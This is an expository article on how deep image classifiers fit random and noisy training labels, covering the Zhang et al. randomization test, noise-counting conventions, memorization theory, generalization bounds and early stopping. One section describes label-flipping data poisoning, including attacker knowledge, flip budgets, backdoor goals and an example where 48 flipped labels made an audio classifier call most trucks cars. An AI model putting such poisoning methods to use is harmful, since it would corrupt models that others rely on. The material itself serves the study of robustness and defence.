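# Deep networks and random training labels: memorization, noise tolerance and deliberate label flipping

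## What are random labels, memorization and label flipping?

Label noise means wrong labels in a machine-learning system's training data. Deep neural networks are the many-layered models behind most current image and language systems. A large network can learn to reproduce randomly assigned labels. Yet when only some labels are wrong, it usually learns the true pattern before it fits the errors, and it sometimes predicts well even when wrong labels far outnumber right ones. Researchers have established most of this using random errors. In label flipping, by contrast, an attacker chooses which training labels to change.

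### Learning from labeled examples

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. In supervised learning, a training algorithm receives examples, each an input with a label that names its class, and adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. Frank Rosenblatt developed an early example, the Perceptron, in 1957. Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how the machine read an image of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 photosensors and computed a weighted sum of their signals. The sign of the sum determined which of two classes the machine chose, and after every mistake it adjusted its weights slightly.

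A deep network stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple nonlinear function between them. For each input it produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The standard measure of error is then the cross-entropy loss, which Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, define as

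loss = −log q,

where q is the probability that the network gives to the labeled class. At q = 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at q = 0.01 it is about 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to the true class. If someone labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the loss on that photograph falls only as the network gives "dog" more probability.

Training lowers the average loss by stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm takes a small random batch of examples, computes the direction of weight change that would reduce the batch's loss fastest, and moves the weights a short step that way before taking the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. With 50,000 examples and batches of 128, an epoch takes 391 steps, and training usually runs for many epochs. On each example, the upward push on the labeled class's score is 1 − q, where q is the probability the network gives that class.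 A wrong label with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets a push of 0.99, close to the maximum, while a right label at 0.95 gets only 0.05.

Training accuracy is the share of training examples whose labels the network reproduces. Test accuracy is the same share on examples the algorithm never used. The gap between the two measures how much of the network's success on the training set fails to carry over to new inputs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on 50,000 images. It reached 100% on the training set and 89% on the test set, a gap of 11 points.

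Three image datasets recur in this research:

- MNIST, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, holds 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.
- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each a color picture of 32 by 32 pixels from one of ten classes.
- ImageNet, in the version that *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) documents, has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

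Interpolation means that a network reproduces every training label, right or wrong. Memorization here means fitting a training label that nothing in the rest of the data supports, so the fit depends on having that example. A network can interpolate without memorizing much. It doesn't need to memorize an ordinary handwritten 7 labeled "7", because thousands of other 7s support that label, but it would have to memorize the same image labeled "2".

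In the extreme case, the experimenter draws each label at random, without regard to the input, and keeps it fixed throughout training. Redrawing the labels at every epoch would leave the network nothing stable to fit. Zhang and colleagues found that their network still reached 100% training accuracy on random labels, with test accuracy no better than guessing.

### Where wrong labels come from

Real datasets contain labeling errors even before experimenters add any. ImageNet's labels came from 48,940 workers in 167 countries on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, according to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025). In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in well-known test sets, then paid workers to check them. They confirmed errors in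 0.15% of MNIST, 0.54% of CIFAR-10 and 5.8% of ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 labeled images that commonly serve as its test set. These figures are lower bounds, since nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a complete relabeling of the same ImageNet images and counted 11.1% of the original labels as wrong. With a second relabeling the figure was 15.7%, so the count depends a good deal on who checks the labels and by what rule.

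To know exactly which labels are wrong, experimenters corrupt a clean dataset themselves. The simplest method is uniform label noise, in which they pick examples at random and give each a label drawn uniformly from all classes. In a dataset of digit images, an image of a 7 is then as likely to be labeled 2 as 1, and the errors are spread across the whole dataset.

In class-dependent noise, the probability of each label depends only on the example's true class, so a blurred picture of a tiger is as likely to be mislabeled as a clear one. Northcutt and colleagues note that in ImageNet, a tiger is more likely to be labeled "cheetah" than "CD player". A table with one row per true class, giving the probability of each possible label, describes such noise completely.

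Under input-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label also depends on the individual input. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) gives the example of sports cars, some of which look more like classic cars than others do and so are mislabeled more often. With medical images, the quality or difficulty of the image affects whether the diagnosis is right. For a task with two classes, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) describes this noise with two error rates that vary from input to input: the chance that a positive example gets a negative label, and the chance that a negative example gets a positive one. The method requires the two rates to add up to less than 1 at every input. If they were 0.3 and 0.7, positive and negative examples would both get a positive label 70% of the time, so the label would carry no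 information about the class.

Input-dependent errors can also be concentrated among similar examples. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* describes a procedure that clusters similar examples and then flips labels cluster by cluster. This produces locally concentrated noise, where wrong labels may outnumber right ones in the affected region even if they are rare in the dataset as a whole.

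People's labeling mistakes don't seem to be uniformly random. For Clothing1M, a large real-world collection of clothing images, *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a statistical test that rejected the assumption that errors are independent of the input. Guo's counts also suggest that the noise isn't uniform, though the most striking one is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. But a classifier that identifies a mislabeled image correctly is counted as wrong, so even evenly scattered errors would be overrepresented in that group.

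Only roughly 1,100 of the 5,400 wrongly labeled images are in that set. For the other four-fifths, at least one classifier predicted the label that the relabelers rejected. If the wrong labels had been spread evenly over the 999 other classes, 66 predictions per image could have matched at most 7% of them. Most of ImageNet's wrong labels must therefore be mistakes that the picture or the labelers' habits made likely.

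A fourth source of wrong labels is an attacker, whose changes need not follow a table of probabilities. The attacker can examine the inputs, the other labels and what a trained model does with them, then decide whether to change each label.

### How to count them

A figure such as "80% noise" can mean different things. Zhang and colleagues replaced each label, with probability p, with a class drawn uniformly at random from all the classes, so some examples got their correct label back by chance. Other researchers leave the true class out of the draw. *NLNL* (2019), which introduces a training method for noisy labels, uses both kinds of noise and calls them "symm-inc" and "symm-exc", for true label included and excluded. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) still uses the second kind, defining the noise rate as the probability that a label is changed to a different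 class.

It helps to keep two terms apart. The corrupted fraction p is the share of examples whose label someone redrew, including the lucky ones. The flipped fraction is the share whose label is actually wrong. If the draw covers all C classes, then on average

- the share of right labels is 1 − p + p/C,
- the share of wrong labels is p(C − 1)/C, and
- each particular wrong class gets p/C.

With ten classes and a corrupted fraction of 80%, a tenth of the redrawn labels, or 8% of the total, are right by chance. Overall, 28% of the labels are then right and 72% are wrong. The wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other classes, 8% each, so the right class is still three and a half times as common as any single wrong class.

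Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, measure label noise in yet another way. They keep every correctly labeled example and add α randomly labeled ones for each, calling α the dilution ratio. With ten classes and α = 100, each correct label is joined by 100 random ones, about ten of which are right by chance. The right class therefore gets about 11 of every 101 labels (10.9%), and each wrong class gets about 10 (9.9%). In general, a dilution ratio of α gives the same mix of labels as a corrupted fraction of α/(1 + α), and the right class leads each wrong one by 1/(1 + α) of the labels.

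| Ten classes | Right labels | Wrong labels | Each wrong class | Lead of the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted fraction 80%, or α = 4 | 28% | 72% | 8% | 20 points |
| Flipped fraction 80% | 20% | 80% | 8.9% | 11.1 points |
| Corrupted fraction 90%, or α = 9 | 19% | 81% | 9% | 10 points |
| Flipped fraction 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | none |
| α = 100 | 10.9% | 89.1% | 9.9% | 1 point |

The two rows for 90% show why the choice of convention matters. The right class keeps a lead of ten points if 90% is the corrupted fraction, but if 90% of the labels are wrong, they carry no information and no method could learn from them. The conventions nearly agree when there are many classes. With ImageNet's 1,000, a corrupted fraction of 80% means 79.9% of the labels are wrong. The conventions differ most with two classes, where the same corrupted fraction means only 40% are wrong.

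Two datasets with the same percentage of correct labels can also contain different numbers of them. Replacing 80% of CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones leaves about 14,000 correct. Diluting the same dataset at α = 4 gives the same mix of labels but keeps all 50,000 original correct labels and adds 200,000 random ones.

### What an attacker may know, change and want

Data poisoning means changing the training data to make a model misbehave. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks that alter only labels, only inputs, or both. Label flipping alters only labels, so someone who inspects the inputs alone will find nothing wrong. The flip budget is the maximum number or share of labels that the attacker can change.

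Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) separates white-box attackers, who know the training data and the details of the model, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about the system beyond the answers it returns. Many studies assume something in between. The attacker in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) knows what family of models the victim will use, but not the training procedure, the loss function or the resulting weights. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) assumes a more capable attacker, who can train their own models on the victim's images before deciding which labels to flip. This attacker can flip up to 1,500 of the 50,000 labels, or 3%.

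Attackers also have different goals. One may want to make the model useless to everybody. Another may want the model to misclassify one particular input or a group of similar inputs. A third may want a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger. If the attacker plants it by changing only the training labels, it is a label-only backdoor.

According to NIST, an attacker who wants to cause general damage may need to flip the labels on a large share of the training data, and the damage usually shows in routine accuracy figures. Several examples with the attacker's label can be enough to cause a chosen error. The difference is partly due to where the flips fall. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, 1,500 flips would mislabel 3% of each class if spread evenly, but 30% of a single class if concentrated there.

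*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tests label flipping on a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. Changing 48 training labels from "truck" to "car", 0.5% of the total, led the model to classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so misclassifying every truck would have lowered accuracy by at most about three points. The 3% figure also implies that the 48 flips changed the labels of about one truck in six, a much larger share than 0.5%.

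Rolnick and colleagues measured a much higher tolerance. On MNIST, they found that a network can classify more than 90% of test images correctly after training on labels of which 89% are wrong. But they state that they modeled wrong labels as the product of an unknown random process, not of an adversary. Their result therefore leaves open whether a system that tolerates this many random errors would also tolerate deliberately chosen ones.

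## Can a deep network fit labels that mean nothing?

A deep network can fit random labels, which have no connection to the images, with the same training settings that people use for true labels. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a randomization test, an idea they took from statistics. They trained a network once on the true labels and once on a copy of the data in which they had replaced every label with a random one, keeping the images, the network and the settings the same.

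### The randomization test

On CIFAR-10 they tried small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two well-known image classifiers. Both are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture and so process neighboring pixels together. They also tried two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plainer networks in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next. The table gives the networks' results without explicit regularization (the usual measures against fitting the training data too closely).

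| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
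| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy. For small Inception, changing only the labels widened the gap between training and test accuracy from 14 to 90 percentage points.

Random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long to fit as true ones, according to a retrospective essay, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. The loss is slow to start falling because the network at first misclassifies almost every example and the examples share no common pattern. It then falls quickly because the labels are the same in every epoch.

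On ImageNet, a harder test, a larger network called Inception V3 reproduced 95.20% of the random training labels, or about 1.2 million. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues hadn't tuned any settings for the random labels, and thought some tuning would probably have raised the training accuracy to 100%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried corrupting the images instead of the labels. First they applied the same shuffle of pixels to every picture, which scrambles the neighborhoods that a convolutional network relies on but keeps the information. Then they gave each picture its own shuffle, and finally they replaced the pictures with Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance. Small Inception fitted the training labels in all three cases. It even began to fit the individually shuffled pictures and the noise sooner than natural images with random labels.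 Zhang and colleagues suggest that random pictures lie farther apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to attach different labels to them.

As the fraction of corrupted labels in CIFAR-10 rose in steps from 0 to 1, the networks fitted the whole training set at every level, and test error climbed steadily toward 90%. At the intermediate levels, the networks learned from the correct labels and also memorized the wrong ones. Research on early learning has found that these usually happen at different times during training.

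### What regularization prevented

Weight decay penalizes large weights. Dropout sets a random selection of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step. Data augmentation trains the network on cropped, rotated or otherwise altered copies of each image. If measures like these explained why networks do well on new images, they should make random labels harder to memorize.

Regularization mostly didn't stop the networks from fitting random labels. On CIFAR-10, with weight decay at its default strength, small Inception and the three-layer MLP still fitted 100% of the random labels, and the one-layer MLP fitted 99.21%. Small Inception fitted 99.93% with random cropping and 99.28% with flips and rotations, though these runs needed more epochs and a changed decay setting. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted 91.18% of the random labels with both dropout and weight decay.

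Of the four networks, only AlexNet failed to converge on random labels with weight decay. With the same penalty, it fitted all the true labels and classified 77.36% of test images correctly. So regularization can sometimes block memorization without preventing ordinary learning, but one network's failure at one default setting is weak evidence for relying on it.

The networks also did not need regularization to do well on true labels, as the table shows, although it helped. On ImageNet, turning off all regularization lowered Inception V3's test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

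### Why enough weights can fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a small network can, in principle, fit any labels at all. Take n distinct inputs, each a list of d numbers, and any n target values. There is a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that outputs exactly the right target on every input. Its hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For an input z the network computes

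c(z) = w₁ · max(a·z − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ · max(a·z − bₙ, 0).

The vector a has d weights and projects each input z onto a line, giving a single number, a·z. The biases b₁ to bₙ and the output weights w₁ to wₙ are the other 2n parameters.

We first choose a so that no two inputs have the same projection. Two distinct inputs have the same projection only if a is perpendicular to the difference between them. There are finitely many pairs, and finitely many such conditions can't rule out every direction, so a suitable a exists. We then number the projections x₁ to xₙ in increasing order and choose b₁ below x₁, b₂ between x₁ and x₂, and so on.

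With this arrangement, hidden unit j outputs zero on every input before the jth and a positive number from the jth onward. Only the first unit is active on the first input, so w₁ alone settles the output there. On the second input two units are active, but w₁ already has its value, which leaves w₂ to make up the difference. Continuing in order,

wᵢ = (yᵢ − the contribution of the earlier units at xᵢ) / (xᵢ − bᵢ),

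where yᵢ is the target. The denominator is always positive, so every step has a solution, whatever the targets are.

Suppose the projected inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the biases 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the targets 1, 0 and 1. The three equations are

- 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2,
- 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6,
- 2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10.

If someone changes the middle target from 0 to 1, the same steps give 2, −4 and 4. The network fits the new label exactly too, and its outputs on the other two inputs stay the same. Between the training inputs, its outputs can fall outside the range of the targets. With the original targets, which were all 0 or 1, a new input that projects to 2.5 gets an output of −2.

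Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images with 28 × 28 pixels and three colors, so d = 2,352. The theorem then requires 102,352 weights for all 50,000 labels, and small Inception has sixteen times as many. The proof requires distinct inputs, since no function can give one image two labels. It also shows only that suitable weights exist. The evidence that stochastic gradient descent finds such weights in practice is experimental.

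Later constructions are much smaller. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, showed that a three-layer network needs only on the order of √N hidden units to memorize most datasets of N points, though the number of weights between those units still grows in proportion to N. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduced the number of weights to √N, up to logarithmic factors, for inputs that aren't too close together.

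The construction packs the dataset into the digits of a few weights, so the network works as a lookup table. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, extend this construction and describe it in three parts. The first projects the inputs onto a line. The second sorts them into blocks and attaches to each input two long binary numbers, which encode the positions and labels of everything in its block. The third unpacks the digits, finds the position that matches the input and returns its label.

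Vardi and colleagues proved that such weights must be extremely precise. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, so storing them in 224 weights (the square root of 50,000) would take more than 700 bits per weight. At least 5,200 ordinary 32-bit weights would be needed, and small Inception has about 300 times that many. Yang and Yang also cite a result that when inputs can be exponentially close together, the number of weights has to grow in proportion to N, even with just two labels.

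### Rademacher complexity and the standard guarantee

Much of the earlier theory explained good test accuracy by limits on what a model could fit. If a family of functions is too rigid to match arbitrary labels, then a member that matches the training labels has probably found something real. Rademacher complexity puts a number on that rigidity. Let H be a family of functions that answer +1 or −1, let x₁ to xₙ be the training inputs, and give each input a label σᵢ by flipping a fair coin. The empirical Rademacher complexity is

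R(H) is the average, over all coin flips, of the largest value of (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) / n that any h in H achieves.

A function that matches a fraction s of the coin flips scores 2s − 1. A family with one fixed function has a complexity of 0, because that function matches half the flips on average. A family that can match every pattern of flips has a complexity of 1.

Cut-off rules, which output −1 below some threshold and +1 above it, fall in between. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, they can produce four of the eight possible labelings. On each of the other four, the best rule gets two of the three inputs right and scores 1/3, so the complexity is (4 × 1 + 4 × 1/3) / 8 = 2/3. The theorem's ReLU network can produce all eight labelings, so its complexity is 1. With 50,000 inputs, the complexity of the cut-off rules falls below 0.021, while a suitably large ReLU network still has complexity 1.

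The standard bound for two classes holds for every function in the family at once. If the training examples are independent draws from the same source as future ones, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + R(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

At n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.018. With 95% confidence, a cut-off rule that gets 10% of the training set wrong will therefore get at most about 14% of new inputs wrong. For a network that can fit any labels, R(H) is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%, which makes it vacuous because no error rate can be higher than that. Small Inception trained on true labels had a test error of about 14%, but the bound would also have held if the error had been 90%.

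The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way using two labels, has the same problem. So does uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example could change the trained model. It depends only on the training algorithm, so it's the same for true labels and random ones. Two of Zhang's coauthors, Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, had earlier based a guarantee on uniform stability.

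Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, turned the experiment into a test for any proposed measure of generalization. The test computes the measure on natural labels and again on random ones. If the two values are the same, the measure can't explain why the network generalizes with natural labels but not with random ones.

### What does this show about generalization?

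Experiments found that deep networks can fit random labels with training error close to zero. Before 2016 it was reasonable to hope that a network's real flexibility was much smaller than its size suggested, perhaps because gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what the network can represent. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the random-label result rules this out. If the reachable functions formed a simple family, training and test error would have to be close. Test error on random labels is bound to be high, so training error would have to be high too.

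*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that this result shows only that the architecture alone can't explain why deep networks generalize, not that they fail to generalize. An explanation must also include something else, such as the size of the trained weights, how far they can be compressed, or the structure of the data.

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2016 that nobody had yet found a "precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that suitable measures had existed for decades and that other models behave the same way. One example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a smooth curve, the best fit under this penalty uses the low powers and predicts well. If the data are pure noise, the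 polynomial also uses the high powers and fits the noise. Wilson also reproduced the partial-corruption experiment on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from the similarity between inputs. It fitted all the altered labels, and its test accuracy declined gradually as more labels were altered.

The two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues had fitted MNIST's training labels exactly by solving one large system of linear equations, with no regularization, and got a test error of 1.2%. Many solutions fit the labels, and gradient descent on a linear model settles on the one with the smallest weights, as measured by their norm. They warned against reading too much into this, because a different preparation of the images halved the test error even though the norm rose from about 220 to 390.

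Wilson's formal answer is a bound that applies to the particular function h that training produced, instead of to everything the network could have become:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

P(h) is a weight given to h before anyone sees the data. If it depends on h's compressed size, a function that compresses to C bits gets a weight of roughly 2 to the power −C. If a network fits all 50,000 training labels and compresses to 4,000 bits, its error on new inputs is at most about 17%, with 95% confidence. A network that has memorized random labels needs at least the 166,000 bits that those labels contain, so its bound is at least 107%. The measure therefore differs between true and random labels, as the 2021 test requires. Wilson cites a related kind of bound, called PAC-Bayes, that certifies an error of at most 16.6% for a real network with millions of weights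 on CIFAR-10.

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such bounds can be informative but doubt that they explain much. In the classical theory, a simple family of functions guarantees a small gap between training and test error whatever the data are like. The newer accounts rely on the simplicity of a single function, but a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. The bound is also tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible, which is an assumption about the data. One could defend this assumption by arguing that the world is simple, that people collect and sort data in ways that leave simple patterns, or that the assumption holds only in some domains, but Sterkenburg and colleagues endorse none of these defenses.

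The bound remains valid despite their objection, because the guarantee holds for a compressed network that fits the labels in any encoding fixed in advance. It is still unexplained why photographs and their true labels allow such a network, and why gradient descent finds one. The essay *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* goes further and still calls the random-label result "genuinely damning" for PAC-Bayes as well as for the older bounds. That seems right for the older bounds but too strong for PAC-Bayes, at least as a test of whether the bound can distinguish true labels from random ones. Whether a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging remains an open question. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that one is, while the essay regards a strong version of it as far from established.

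Sterkenburg and colleagues set out an argument that applies directly to wrong labels. Suppose a random 10% of the labels are wrong in both the training set and the test set. Even a classifier that always predicts the true class will disagree with about 10% of the test labels. A network that interpolates has zero training error, so the gap between its training and test error is at least ten percentage points, and no theorem can guarantee that the gap will vanish with more data. The network may still predict the true classes well, which researchers call benign overfitting.

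### What networks still learn from random labels

A common measure of memorization, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, credit to Vitaly Feldman, compares two probabilities:

memorization of an example = P(the network gives its label after training with the example) − P(the network gives its label after training without it).

For an ordinary handwritten 7, both probabilities are close to 1, so the score is near 0. For a random label among ten classes, they are about 1 and 0.1, so the score is about 0.9. Training on random labels is therefore nearly pure memorization of the labels, although the network still learns something about the images.

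Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained VGG16, another convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different images. The network learned the second set faster than one that started from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. Training tends to enlarge the weights, which alone can speed up later learning, but the advantage persisted when they shrank the weights back to their original size before training on the second set.

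Part of the explanation lies in the first layer. Small patches of natural images vary much more along some directions, called principal components, than along others, partly because neighboring pixels tend to have similar brightness. Maennel and colleagues proved, for inputs with a Gaussian distribution, that training on random labels aligns the variation of the first layer's weights with these directions. The proof uses the symmetry of the setup, in which the starting weights favor no direction and the labels carry no information, so only the inputs can make one direction different from another. The team measured nearly the same alignment on CIFAR-10, which isn't Gaussian.

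They then checked whether alignment accounts for the faster learning. In a simple network, they replaced the trained first-layer filters with random ones that had the same pattern of variation, and this recovered almost all of the gain. They could also compute the filters from the images alone, without using random labels. When they did this for three layers, test accuracy was 40% instead of 31% after 100 training steps, and 56% instead of 53% after 1,000 steps.

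With a different starting scale and number of random classes, training on random labels instead made VGG16 learn the second set more slowly. Many units in its later layers had become so specialized that they stopped responding when the task changed, though this effect was weaker in wider networks. Whether the random-label stage sped up or slowed down later learning, it lowered the final test accuracy on real labels.

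*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the random-label experiment and measures the rank of the inner layers, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer can transform its input. The rank was low after training on true labels and much higher after training on random ones. This fits the bit count above, because unrelated answers take more room to store than a common pattern.

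Wei and colleagues describe work in which networks trained with data augmentation learned useful features from randomly labeled images. This makes sense because all the altered copies of an image share its random label, so the network can fit the labels partly by learning to ignore changes such as a shift or a crop. This ability carries over to new images.

### New images and larger datasets

Networks that memorize the same random labels can still classify new images differently. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on the same random labels for CIFAR-10, changing only the random starting weights. By the end of training, the networks' predictions matched almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, the predictions became more confident but also differed more from one network to another as training went on. Across many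 random sets of starting weights, the predicted class of a test image was spread evenly over the ten classes. When networks were trained on true labels, their predictions mostly matched on the test images too.

The networks' answers on new images depend on their starting weights. This rules out the idea that every network copies the label of the most similar training image, with all of them using the same measure of similarity, because they would then give the same answers.

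Attri and Guth also varied the width of the networks and the size of the training set. With random labels, the width needed to fit everything grew roughly as the number of examples to the power 0.4, so twice the data needed about a third more width. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so twice as many labels needed about 1.7 times as many weights. This growth is much faster than the √N growth of the constructions that use the fewest weights, and not much slower than growth in proportion to the number of labels.

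They were also surprised that the network needed fewer passes through the data (epochs) to fit 95% of the labels when the training set was larger. For n examples, the number of epochs was close to a + b/n. With random labels, a was 34.7 and b was between 72,000 and 78,000, which gives about 59 epochs for 3,125 images and 36 for all 50,000. With true labels, b was almost the same but a was only 10.3, which gives about 12 epochs for the full set. Random labels therefore took about three times as many epochs on the full set, which is within the range found in the earlier experiments.

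Multiplying the formula by n gives a total of an + b presentations, which looks like a fixed start-up phase of some 75,000 presentations followed by about 35 for each example. Unrelated examples seem to help each other, but a larger dataset may need fewer epochs only because it spreads the start-up phase over more examples. However, the number of epochs also fell when Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset, and they don't claim to know the mechanism.

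### What perfect training accuracy can't reveal

Small Inception scored 100% on CIFAR-10's training set with both true and random labels, so its training accuracy alone doesn't show which labels it had learned. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) sum up the experiment similarly in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, writing that we may learn "nothing at all" about a network's performance on new examples from its performance on its training data.

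The same goes for labels that an attacker has chosen. The theorem covers every labeling of distinct inputs, wherever the labels came from. In practice too, the networks fitted the training set at every corrupted fraction from 0 to 1. A developer who sees 100% training accuracy therefore knows only that the network reproduces all the training labels, including the attacker's.

Other signals from these experiments are not much better at revealing flipped labels. Training takes two or three times as long when all the labels are random, but an attacker who can flip only a few labels leaves most of the dataset intact, so training may not slow noticeably. Separately trained networks clearly disagreed when the labels had no pattern, but if an attacker relabels one kind of truck as "car", the networks could all learn that pattern and agree. Accuracy on held-out images is more informative, provided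 that the attacker couldn't change the test labels and the damage is widespread enough to affect the average.

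## Does a network learn the true pattern before the wrong labels?

When some training labels are wrong, a network usually learns the true pattern first and memorizes the wrong labels later. Researchers call the first phase, when accuracy on the true labels rises, early learning. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). Zhang and colleagues had shown that a network can fit random labels, and Arpit's team wanted to know whether it fits ordinary data in the same way.

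### Easy and hard examples

If a network memorized its training set, every example should be about equally hard to fit. Arpit and colleagues tested this by training a small network for one epoch 100 times, each time with new starting weights and a new order of examples. They then counted how many of the 100 networks got each of 1,000 examples wrong. If every example had a 50% chance of a wrong answer, about 95% of the counts would lie between 40 and 60.

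With real data, the counts varied far more. After one epoch, nearly all the networks got certain examples right and certain others wrong. The easy examples presumably fit patterns that a network learns quickly. When random noise replaced the images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. With real images and random labels, the differences were small but still larger than chance would produce. One likely reason is that some random labels happen to match the labels of similar images.

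The team also used 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits to measure each example's influence on later training, meaning how strongly the average loss after a number of further steps depended on that example's pixels. Only some examples had a strong influence when the data was real, but nearly all did when it was random, as one would expect if the network has to store each random example separately.

### The critical sample ratio

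To follow how complicated a network's answers become during training, Arpit and colleagues introduced the critical sample ratio. An input x is a critical sample if there is another input x̂ such that

- the network predicts a different class for x̂ than for x, and
- no pixel of x̂ differs from the same pixel of x by more than r.

The critical sample ratio is the share of inputs in a dataset that are critical samples. An input x is a critical sample if it lies close to a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, whatever its true class. For the distance r, the team used 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to see.

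For example, ten inputs might lie at the points 1 to 10 on a line, with r = 0.6. If the network predicts one class up to 5.5 and another beyond it, only 5 and 6 are critical, so the ratio is 20%. If the input at 3 has a wrong label and the network fits it, new boundaries at 2.5 and 3.5 make 2, 3 and 4 critical too, and the ratio rises to 50%.

Nobody can check every possible change to an image, so the team searched by repeatedly moving the pixels along the gradient and adding random noise. The search can miss a change that exists, so the measured ratio is a lower bound. On CIFAR-10, the ratio on validation images (images held out to monitor training) rose gradually and then leveled off. It was higher for networks trained on random labels or random images than for one trained on the real data.

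The main experiment used MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set. As training continued, the network fitted the wrong labels, validation accuracy fell and the critical sample ratio rose sharply. The peak was also lower for noisier datasets, so the wrong labels did some damage even early in training.

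### Early stopping

Early stopping takes advantage of this order by ending training near the peak. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, tried it on 50,000 MNIST images with a four-layer network of 4.8 million weights. After 200 epochs the network had fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, and classified new images poorly. When they stopped after a few epochs, test accuracy stayed high even with 50% of the training labels redrawn at random. The network also gave the true class for close to 100% of the training images, although about 45% of them had a wrong label, since a tenth of the redrawn labels were right by chance.

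To find the peak, a developer needs held-out examples, and their labels may be wrong too. With uniform label noise this does little harm. If a is the network's accuracy on the true classes, p the corrupted fraction and C the number of classes, then on average

accuracy on the noisy held-out labels = (1 − p)a + p/C.

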